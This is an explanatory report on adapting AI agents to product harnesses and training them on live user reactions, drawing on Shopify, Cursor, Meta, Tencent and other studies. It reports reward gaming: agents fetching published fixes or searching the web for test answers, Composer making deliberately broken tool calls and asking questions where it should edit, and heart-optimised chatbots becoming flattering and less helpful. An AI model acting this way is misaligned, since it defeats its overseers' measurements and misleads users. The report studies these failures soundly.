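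Realism can also make cheating easier. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested coding agents on bugs that programmers had already fixed. In early runs with web access, agents based on DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

### Shopify's workflow agent

Shopify, which provides software for online shops, trained a model for a product much closer to office work. Its assistant, Sidekick, turns a merchant's request into an automated workflow, such as one that emails the owner when stock runs low. Sidekick originally used another company's model with written instructions. Shopify replaced that model with a version of Qwen3-32B that it had trained to imitate good examples, without RL. The new agent is 2.2 times as fast and 68% cheaper, and Shopify says it outperforms closed models.

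At first Shopify had no conversations to train on, so it used workflows that merchants had built by hand and that had run in the past week. It asked a stronger model to write a request that could have led to each workflow, and constructed the tool calls an ideal agent would have made.

Shopify stores workflows as deeply nested JSON, a data format in which program-like logic is awkward to write. Models' training data contains little code like that but a great deal of Python, so the team trained the model to write workflows in Python and built a translator between the two formats. With the same training examples, the share of workflows free of technical errors rose by 22 percentage points, and the share that did what the merchant wanted rose by 13. Adapting the interface to the model in this way is sometimes easier than training the model to suit the interface.

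Tiny mismatches between training and the product also lowered performance. One tool was named `flow_app_agent_task_search` in the training data and `task_search` in the product, and accuracy improved when the team made the names match. Changing the order of the tools in the instructions lowered performance, as did an extra field in a tool's response. Shopify reports that every difference it removed improved its scores. The product team often rewrote the tool descriptions, and each time the training data had to change too.

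Even so, training on the product's tools wasn't enough. The model matched the old agent on a benchmark of 300 handmade examples, so Shopify gave it 1% of real traffic. Merchants switched on its workflows 35% less often than the old agent's. The benchmark covered what the team expected merchants to ask for, but merchants also wanted to edit existing workflows, set up emails, connect other companies' services, or ask questions. Workflows involving email made up a quarter of the failures.

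The team added examples for the weak areas. It also adjusted a language model to agree with human ratings, then had it judge the conversations. According to Shopify, this closed the gap in two weeks. The company now retrains the model weekly, adding conversations in which the merchant switched on the workflow and the judge gave a high score. It does not rely only on whether the merchant switched on the workflow, because a merchant may ignore a good one for unrelated reasons.

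This is good evidence for the weak claim, since real use revealed whole categories of request that the practice tasks had missed. The evidence for the strong claim is less clear. Merchants' reactions now help select the examples used to update the weights, but Shopify added handmade examples at the same time and did not report the effects separately.

### The case against a close fit

A developer may not need to fit a model to its product. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol let a company describe a tool once for use by many agents, and general models have been trained on many tools. In a testimonial that OpenAI chose for *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for a general model, a customer reports putting the model into the harness of the coding agent Devin on launch day and getting its best results yet on an internal test.

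Liu and Han provide stronger evidence. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses and, unlike most earlier studies, repeated runs with nothing changed. No harness was consistently best. On a large set of bug fixes, switching between two harnesses with the same model changed the result by no more than 5 percentage points in eight of the twelve comparisons. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

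The exceptions involved one harness, OpenCode. It trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue responses that hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led one of the others by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

A model does not always do best in its own maker's harness. *SWE-Serve* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 53 engineering tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, and both scored 75.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex, and Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

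Other studies report larger differences. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven harnesses with three models, running each pairing three times, and the same harness did best with every model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. But if a harness is better for every model, that is a reason to build a better harness, and it does not show that a model needs training in a particular one. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), for example, a harness refined automatically with GPT-5.4 also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8% without retraining.

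Narrow training, however, can make a model depend on the tools it was trained with, so that it performs worse when they change. Liu and Han cite a 2026 study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on attempts from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less. Products change their tools often. Popular coding harnesses release more than two new versions a day, according to another study that Liu and Han cite.

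### Thirty points on ARC-AGI-3

Harnesses can affect the best general models a great deal as well, at least when a task requires a long memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tests models in a deliberately plain harness. OpenAI's models have done much better in a harness that handles their memory the way OpenAI's own products do:

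| Model | Plain harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The newest pair of scores is from ARC Prize in November 2026, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the first gap. The plain harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also discarded the oldest moves when the history grew too long. The adapted harness kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, as OpenAI does when it trains its models and runs them in ChatGPT.

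By the time ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the plain harness let a model carry forward notes of its choice, but the gap between the plain and adapted harnesses was still 37 points. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7% in the plain one at maximum effort.

These gaps show how large a harness's effect can be, but they don't measure learned habits alone. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, whatever their training. ARC Prize now reports both scores because it wants a fair comparison between companies but also thinks a truly general AI should manage in the plain harness.

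An email agent on a long task could have the same problem. It might still have both invoices in its history but have lost its conclusion that the second replaced the first.

### Practising in several harnesses

Developers can also vary the harness during training, so that no single set of quirks is worth learning. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same tasks, one in a harness called ZeroClaw and the other in three different harnesses. Their success rates on a test of agent tasks were:

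| Training | In ZeroClaw | In OpenClaw | In Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Most of the first copy's gains in ZeroClaw did not carry over to the other harnesses. The second copy, which had practised in all three, did better than the first in each of them, even ZeroClaw. The comparison doesn't show how it would do in a fourth.

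*Harness-S* (2026) tested a small model in harnesses it had not trained in, using bug-fixing tasks and AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that includes email. The model still did better than models trained by other methods in Claude Code and OpenClaw, but it scored lower there than in the harness it had trained in.

Commercial harnesses are hard to use for this because their parts depend on one another. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes building many "mini-harnesses" instead, with instructions, tools and memory handling that developers can recombine freely. In the lamp invoice example, the search tool could return 5 results in some attempts and 20 in others. The model couldn't then rely on a fixed habit, so training would encourage it to check whether the list is complete.

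How closely a model should be fitted to specific tools depends on who controls them. Shopify owns both its workflow product and its model, and can retrain within a week when a tool changes. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots have to work in apps owned by other companies, which can change a search limit without notice. For agents like these, training on many versions of a mailbox is safer than training on a perfect copy of one.

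## What do users' reactions reveal about whether a task went well?

The grading program in the lamp example gives full marks to the wrong draft, because only the manager knows that she agreed to buy the four extra lamps. Her reaction to the draft could reveal the mistake. But people accept and reject drafts for many reasons, so a developer who trains an agent on their reactions has to work out which reactions reflect the quality of the draft.

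Code is easier to grade than email. A set of tests runs in minutes, usually gives the same result each time, and lets a developer compare eight versions of a fix. An email to a supplier has no such test. The manager who asked for a reply didn't mention that she wants to stay on good terms with this supplier, and she may not have thought about it until she read a curt draft. The consequences also appear late. The supplier may take three days to answer, and an accountant may not notice an overpayment until the end of the quarter. The email can also make work for people whose reactions the agent's developer never receives, such as the supplier's clerk who has to look up an order number that it left out.

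Nobody finds out what a different reply would have achieved, either. If the supplier corrects the bill after a blunt email, the manager will be pleased, but she will never know whether a friendlier one would have got her a discount. Emails that the agent overlooks are even harder to learn from. At first, Siegler kept checking his inbox because he didn't trust his agents to tell him what mattered, but after a few months he has largely left the job to them. If an agent now misses an important message, he may find out only when the sender complains, and until then a log of his reactions will look like that of a satisfied user.

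### What each reaction shows

A thumbs-up shows that the user liked a reply when they read it. Asking for ratings can interrupt people's work, so Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for unprompted feedback in two large collections of chat logs. Praise was rare, and it could reward the wrong behavior, since some users praised the model for going along with improper requests or to encourage it to break its rules. The next section covers two attempts to train on this kind of approval, Meta's reward for users' reactions and OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

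An edit shows exactly which words the user would not send. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live hospital trials, clinicians needed to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. But the amount of editing depends heavily on the editor. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Some of this variation is personal style, and fitting drafts to the individual doctor cut editing by 26%, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

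People also stop editing before a draft is perfect. The manager might correct the number of lamps and leave a clumsy greeting. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, consider three ways to learn from edits. An agent can be trained to imitate the edited text, to prefer it to the original draft, or to reduce the amount of editing needed. They tested the first two on email writing, with a language model playing the user. The untrained agent's drafts needed edits equal to about half their length. Imitation lowered this to 42% when the training data came from users who corrected everything, and to 45% when they corrected only some things at a time. Training on the preference lowered it to 34% in both cases. On a summarising task with thorough editors, however, imitation did much better than training on the preference.

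A user who sends a draft unchanged may have missed an error, so sending it doesn't show that the draft was correct. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, and all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics. 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, so asking their opinion would not have exposed the problem. Because no real patients were at risk, the doctors may have read less carefully than usual. The review *For the record* notes that omissions are especially easy to miss because the reader has to recognise what is absent. For example, a draft can read well even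 if it never mentions a supplier's corrected invoice.

A user may discard a draft because it is bad or because they didn't want one. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a system that drafted replies to more than 55,000 patient messages. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). But the system wrote a draft for every message, and 80% of messages got no reply. A reward that counted every unused draft as a failure would mostly penalise the model for drafting replies to messages that didn't need them. Whether staff used a draft also depended on taste, since doctors preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones. At a Dutch hospital, clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, according to *AI-generated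 draft replies to patient messages*.

**Undoing.** If the manager moves an archived message back to her inbox, she has seen what the agent did and reversed it. This is better evidence of a mistake than an unused draft, although she may have changed her mind. The hospital systems could not produce this signal because they only wrote drafts. For an email agent, undoing covers only actions the user notices and can reverse. Most mail programs allow at most a few seconds to recall a sent message, so a reward that relied on undoing would miss some of the worst mistakes.

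A dissatisfied user may repeat the request in other words, say that the answer is wrong, or ask for something it left out. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback, mostly negative, in more than half of the later ones. Satisfied users have less reason to keep writing, so long conversations probably look worse than average. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback, but it found only 36% of the messages that contained any, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. Newer models are probably better at this.

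**A correction in words**, such as "I agreed to the extra four by phone", gives the agent more information than any of the other signals, but it may apply only to this user or this order. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to sort critical feedback from real chats. The model classified only 47.9% of this feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. As an example of feedback that should not, the paper describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan.

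### The user who rejects every draft

Siegler turns down every reply his agents draft because he isn't ready to let AI write for him, "not because they're bad." Suppose a developer trains on a reward of 1 for each draft the user sends and 0 for each one they discard. With only one draft per request, the developer can't compare it with other attempts at the same request and has to use another baseline, such as the average reward over all users. If users send 40% of drafts, each of Siegler's rejections gets an advantage of 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. Training then makes the model less likely to write drafts like these, even though Siegler didn't think they were bad.

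If people like Siegler were spread evenly over all kinds of email, their rejections would mostly weaken the signal. The greater danger is that they differ from other users. Suppose that people who insist on writing their own replies get more of the complicated mail that calls for a detailed answer. With invented numbers, the log might show:

| Drafts sent | Short drafts | Detailed drafts |
|---|---|---|
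| Users open to drafts | 54 of 90 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Users who reject every draft | 0 of 10 | 0 of 50 |
| All users | 54 of 100 (54%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

People who are open to drafts send detailed ones more often than short ones. Across all users, though, short drafts have a higher send rate, so the simple reward would train the model to write short ones. If the reward penalizes rejected drafts but not leaving a message alone, it might also teach the agent to draft less, which would suit Siegler but annoy everyone who wants drafts.

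One remedy is to compare each reaction with the same user's average. Siegler's average is 0, so another rejection gets an advantage of 0 and has no effect on the model. This method requires enough drafts per user to estimate the average, and the model learns nothing from users who always react the same way.

Someone like him gives more useful feedback when asked to choose between two drafts of the same reply. His reluctance to use AI applies equally to both, so it can't affect which one he chooses. He might well prefer the draft with the right facts, even if he wouldn't send either. But he already finds reviewing one draft tedious, and he would soon stop cooperating if an agent regularly showed him two.

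The agent could also ask Siegler why he discarded a draft, with a few answers to tap: "wrong facts", "wrong tone", "no reply needed", "I'd rather write it myself". If he picks the last one, the developer should leave the rejection out of training, and the agent should stop drafting for him. People don't always know or give their real reason, so the developer should sometimes check these answers against what the user wrote instead. If Siegler's own email makes the same points as the draft he rejected, the draft was probably sound.

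### Does a complaint help the model improve?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much an explanation adds. They took strong answers to difficult questions, many of them about mathematics or code, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each. The same model and a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair the answers with varying amounts of feedback. The share of errors they fixed was:

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
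|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong with it | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even just being told that an answer was wrong helped the models a little, and an explanation helped the weaker model a great deal. However, these models only revised their existing answers. Training on feedback has to improve answers to later requests, when the feedback is no longer there.

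Liu and colleagues tested this on logs and got mixed results. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, once using the complaint and once using only the original request. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewrites of each kind. With data from WildChat, a collection of everyday requests to GPT models, the rewrites based on complaints raised Vicuna's score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. On a test of longer, more complex requests, they lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer requests already spelled out what the user wanted. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

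Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute part of the disappointing results to the graders. Liu and colleagues had also used a reward model, which scores answers, to compare rewrites made with and without the user's complaint. It preferred the rewrite informed by the complaint only 19% of the time when it could not see the complaint, and 48% when it could. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 1,000 real complaints. For cases in which only the revision that used the feedback had fixed the problem, they asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected one only 34% of the time. It tended to prefer improvements in style over corrections of substance.

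The real complaints give weaker evidence because Gemini 3.1 Pro had also labeled which revisions fixed the problem, and its labels agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. The planted errors give firmer evidence because the correct answer was known and the agreement was strong. Even so, the judge chose the corrected version of Gemini 3 Flash's revisions only 54.6% of the time.

A developer training an email agent could run into the same problem when using a language model as a grader. After the manager mentions her phone call, the right reply accepts the bill for 44 lamps. A grader given only the order and the invoice would score a polished email disputing the bill above one accepting it, so the grader also needs the manager's correction.

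### Sorting feedback before training on it

A single message can contain several kinds of feedback. Suppose the manager writes, "You used the old invoice. Make it friendlier. And when is my dentist appointment?" *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits such messages into parts and sorts each part by its relation to the original task. A "Fix" is something every good answer needed, such as using the current invoice. A "Spec" is an optional preference that suits some situations, such as a friendlier tone. A "Null", such as the question about the dentist, gives no reliable guidance on how to improve the answer.

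The SLIFT method trains two small add-ons to the same model. One learns from Fixes and changes the model's default behaviour. The other learns from Specs. It reads each new answer and decides whether to suggest a refinement, so a request for warmth in one email doesn't make every email warm. Nulls have no effect.

On MemoryBench, a test of learning from past feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. A method that learned from each whole message reached only 49.6. With Ministral3-14B, the score rose from 49.8 to 53.2, but only to 51.1 when Fixes and Specs went through the same add-on. These tests used a language model in place of the user. Li and colleagues also trained on logs of real conversations, which made the models better at following instructions, but did not run a live test.

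Simulated users gave much better feedback than real ones. Li and colleagues counted feedback as fully usable if it concerned the answer, identified a real problem, and was specific enough to act on. The simulated users' first response met all three criteria in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. Nulls made up about 38% of the parts in the real logs and about 26% in the simulated ones. Results from simulated complaints therefore probably overstate how much the same method would gain from the feedback of real office users.

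Even with sorting, the agent could learn the wrong lesson from the phone call. The manager's correction was necessary for a good reply, so a classifier might label it a Fix. Training would then make the model more likely to accept the bill for 44 lamps when it has *not* heard about a phone call, and the agent would learn to approve bills that exceed the order. The useful lesson is to ask the manager before disputing an invoice. Her correction doesn't say this, so a developer would have to infer it, in line with the weak claim.

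### Learning from purchases

Some products record a clear outcome, such as a purchase, as well as what users say. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logs from Jingyan, a shopping agent used by customers of the Chinese retailer JD.com. Their method, LOFA, starts with about 6,300 conversations that ended in a purchase. The model ranks the available products and is trained with GRPO to place the one the customer bought near the top. It receives a reward of 1 if that product is first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third, and 0 if below tenth. An answer in an invalid format receives −1.

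The second stage turns each customer's written reaction into word-by-word guidance, much as Hübotter and colleagues did with error messages, so that the model learns to meet the objection before the customer raises it. Only 8% of the 8,249 reactions explicitly criticised the agent for ignoring a stated requirement. In 66%, the customer added a condition that the agent could have worked out from the context, and in 24%, the customer rejected the result without giving a useful reason.

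| Training | Purchased item ranked first | Customer's objection resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Reactions only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then reactions | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Training on purchases taught the model which products to recommend, and training on users' reactions taught it to answer objections, with little overlap between what it learned from each. An email agent querying an invoice might similarly learn from the supplier's correction whether the query worked, and from the manager's edits how she wanted it phrased.

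Zhang and colleagues tested the model on held-out logs, so no customer shopped with the trained version. A language model judged whether each new answer resolved the customer's objection. Before training, the judge passed 78% of the model's answers to rejections without a reason, a far higher share than for the other types, perhaps because it had so little to check them against. In one published example, a customer wanted clothes that would arrive the same day, and the old agent offered sets that would arrive the next day. The trained model recommended sets from two of the same brands and told the customer that they qualified for express delivery. The judge counted the objection as resolved, although confirming that would have required an actual delivery.

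### Learning from finished work

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) did give their trained model to live users. They work on CodeBuddy, a Tencent product that suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. Their system, Echo, uses the code the programmer leaves in the file and ignores whether they pressed a feedback button. When it makes a suggestion, it records the code just before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves on, it treats whatever is now between those two pieces of code as the right answer. A language model trims this to the length of a sensible suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords. The suggestion model then learns to produce the programmer's version from the start.

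Echo also learns when not to make a suggestion. Dong and colleagues included one example without a suggestion for every ten that had one, because a larger share made the model make suggestions too rarely. In the same way, an email agent could learn from the messages a user never answers.

Over five months, the share of code suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it was 37.6% with the new model and 25.0% with the old one, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's staff. The rise within Tencent reflects all the changes that Dong and colleagues made to the system during those months. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a programmer can accept code with a bug in it, just as a user can send a flawed draft unchanged.

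This supports the strong claim, because training on users' own work updated the model's weights and live users then accepted more suggestions. The training data was also heavily selected. CodeBuddy's 10,000 daily users each made about 273 requests a day, or 2.7 million in total, while the main training set contained 50,000 examples, less than 2% of one day's requests.

The method would be harder to apply to email, and Dong and colleagues list most of the reasons. A programmer's final version may be a quick workaround, but it usually has to run, whereas nothing stops the manager from sending a hasty reply from her phone. Many kinds of writing also have no single correct version. And when work takes days or weeks, it is hard to tell which suggestion led to the result. By the time the supplier settles the lamp invoice, the manager may have sent two more emails and made another phone call.

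## What has training on live users achieved, and what has it broken?

Tencent's Echo learned from programmers' finished code over five months. Cursor takes only a few hours to release a new version of a model, score users' reactions to it and update the weights, and it releases the next version the same day. Meta and OpenAI have also rewarded models for users' approval, but updated them more slowly. In live tests, users responded better to the new models from Cursor, Meta and OpenAI, which supports the strong claim. All three companies' models also developed unwanted behaviour, such as deliberately broken tool calls and flattery.

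### Cursor Tab

Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and the next edit is sometimes impossible to predict, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing.

A filter in front of the model can hide some unwanted suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives the example of GitHub Copilot. In 2022, Copilot's filter scored each case on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor used RL because it wanted the model itself to avoid making unwanted suggestions.

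In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user has a probability *p* of accepting a suggestion, then showing it earns on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only if *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15, so training favours showing the first and hiding the second. The model never has to output a probability. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

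Each update needs on-policy data, which here means users' reactions to the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version and collect reactions to it before making the next update. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. If users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Tab had mainly learned to hold back suggestions that users would have rejected. Cursor compared the new model with the previous Tab model, not with one trained on a stored log of the same reactions, so the result doesn't show how much the constant releases added.

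*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the team behind RLinf, an open-source RL system, rebuilt the method for a free code editor plug-in. GRPO does not work here because a user sees only one response to each request, so the team used a form of PPO without its usual second model, which predicts results. The team also had too few real users, so a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This shows that training can work with one response per request, but it is not evidence that training works with the reactions of real programmers, which are much less consistent than a single judge's scores.

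### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is closer to an email agent than Tab is, because it reads files, runs commands and makes changes over many steps. Cursor already trains it in close copies of its product. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, point out that the copies leave out the person who directs the agent, who is much harder to simulate than a computer. Their answer is to train on real sessions as well. Each cycle has five stages:

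1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, until Cursor has billions of tokens of interactions.
2. Cursor's servers turn these responses into rewards.
3. The training software works out how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, to make sure it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it to people who use Auto, a setting that chooses the model for them.

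The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version that Cursor is updating. Older data would make it easier to overcorrect. Suppose users complain that Composer explains too much, and an update makes it briefer. If training keeps using the old complaints, Composer will keep getting briefer even after users start complaining that it explains too little.

The batches have to be large because each reaction is a noisy measure of the agent's work. In simulation, a developer can reduce the noise by running the same task many times. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks helped train Composer, mentioned 16 or 128 attempts per task in his interview with Sequoia Capital. A live request gets only one attempt, so the developer has to average over many users instead, and halving the noise takes four times as many reactions.

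Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that live training is "pretty inefficient", partly because processors stand idle while Cursor waits for data. It also can't turn a bad agent into a good one, since people won't use a bad agent and so won't give it feedback. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first, where failed attempts waste some computing time but don't frustrate customers.

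In an A/B test, in which Cursor randomly assigned users to one of two versions, live training improved Composer 1.5 on all three published measures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are modest gains on top of extensive training in simulation. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Still, whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than whether the programmer accepted it, because programmers can change their minds after accepting an edit.

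### How Composer gamed its reward

At first, Cursor made the mistake of discarding any example that contained an invalid tool call. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a hard task, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely. Attempts with an invalid call never enter the training data, so nothing makes them less likely. Because the probabilities of everything the model might do add up to 1, invalid calls gain some of the probability that honest attempts lose.

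Composer learned to make broken tool calls deliberately when it was likely to fail, because examples with broken calls were being discarded from training. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. A developer of an email agent could easily make the same mistake by discarding every session in which the mail server returned an error. This could train the agent to cause errors whenever a request looked difficult.

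In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid losing points for bad code by asking a question instead of editing. With the same invented rewards, an edit that has a 40% chance of being right earns −0.2 on average, and a question earns 0. Tab's reward also gave 0 for doing nothing, but that was helpful because a programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing, while one who gets a question has to stop and answer it.

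Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never made asking another question a worse choice than making a risky edit, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward until the share held steady. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

The developer of an email agent would find this hard to balance. With the lamp invoice, the agent should ask the office manager a question, because only she knows about the phone call. If it loses points for every question, it will learn to dispute the bill without asking, but with no penalty it may ask her which greeting she prefers. The developer could reward a question according to whether her answer changed the facts or the decision in the draft.

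### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues admit that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, since it can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects users' reactions and turns them into rewards. But they argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and will object if it isn't done, so each attempt to cheat alerts Cursor to a problem in its training.

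Cursor's own experience supports only part of this argument. It spotted the surplus of questions by watching a statistic that it could also have tracked in a simulation. It used monitoring agents, without help from users, to catch cheating in Composer 2.5's simulated tasks. In one case, the model had worked around a task by decompiling Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Robinson describes agents that searched a project's history and the web for the answers to test problems. Cursor then removed the history and limited which sites the agents could visit.

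The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, so that a higher reward means a better model. Both of Composer's tricks worked because its reward didn't fully capture what users wanted. Users are likely to expose failures that they can see and that matter to them immediately, such as code that won't run, but they are much less likely to expose an agent that hides a failure or flatters them.

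Simulated training can also cause problems that show up only when people use the model. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that more RL raised their coding model's score on a public test by 11%. The extra training also made the model overthink and check its work excessively, which is tiresome for anyone waiting for an answer. A developer has to learn about such problems from users, but can then fix them by changing the simulated tasks or the reward.

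Much of Cursor's development now works like that. Robinson describes an outer loop, in which ratings, comments and A/B tests show the company what to improve, and an inner loop, in which it trains the model on new tasks with suitable rewards. In July 2026, Cursor released Grok 4.5 with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which has acquired the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including recorded work between developers and agents, followed by RL in constructed environments, but does not mention live training. In it, Cursor acknowledges that it accidentally included an old copy of its own code, the source of most CursorBench tasks, in the training data. If that happened in a five-hour cycle, a bad update could pass a test meant to stop it.

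### Meta's heart reactions

Meta used a simpler signal for its Meta AI chatbot, the heart (or "love" reaction) that users can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A thumbs-up was a weaker predictor. But users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, mostly in personal or emotional conversations, and often as a way of saying goodbye.

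A signal this rare is hard to train on directly, so Meta trained a reward model to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart, using a million examples, 10% of which had received one. Meta then tested the reward model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. It compared the model's average score for each version's replies to 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts when users had tried that version. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

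This is useful for choosing between models before release. Training on the score is riskier, because none of the ten versions had been optimised for hearts. A model trained to raise the score may learn to write replies that get hearts without being any better.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model. All three had the same weights on helpfulness and safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

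| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is statistically clear, but it amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 9.7% gain could plausibly be anything from about 1% to 19%. The reward model had predicted gains of 33% and 18%, so it somewhat overestimated both, but it ranked the three versions correctly.

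Hearts were a poor measure of help. The replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was also bad at telling true statements from false ones. According to the paper's introduction, helpfulness and safety were maintained, but the helpfulness score fell by 16% in the version with the most hearts.

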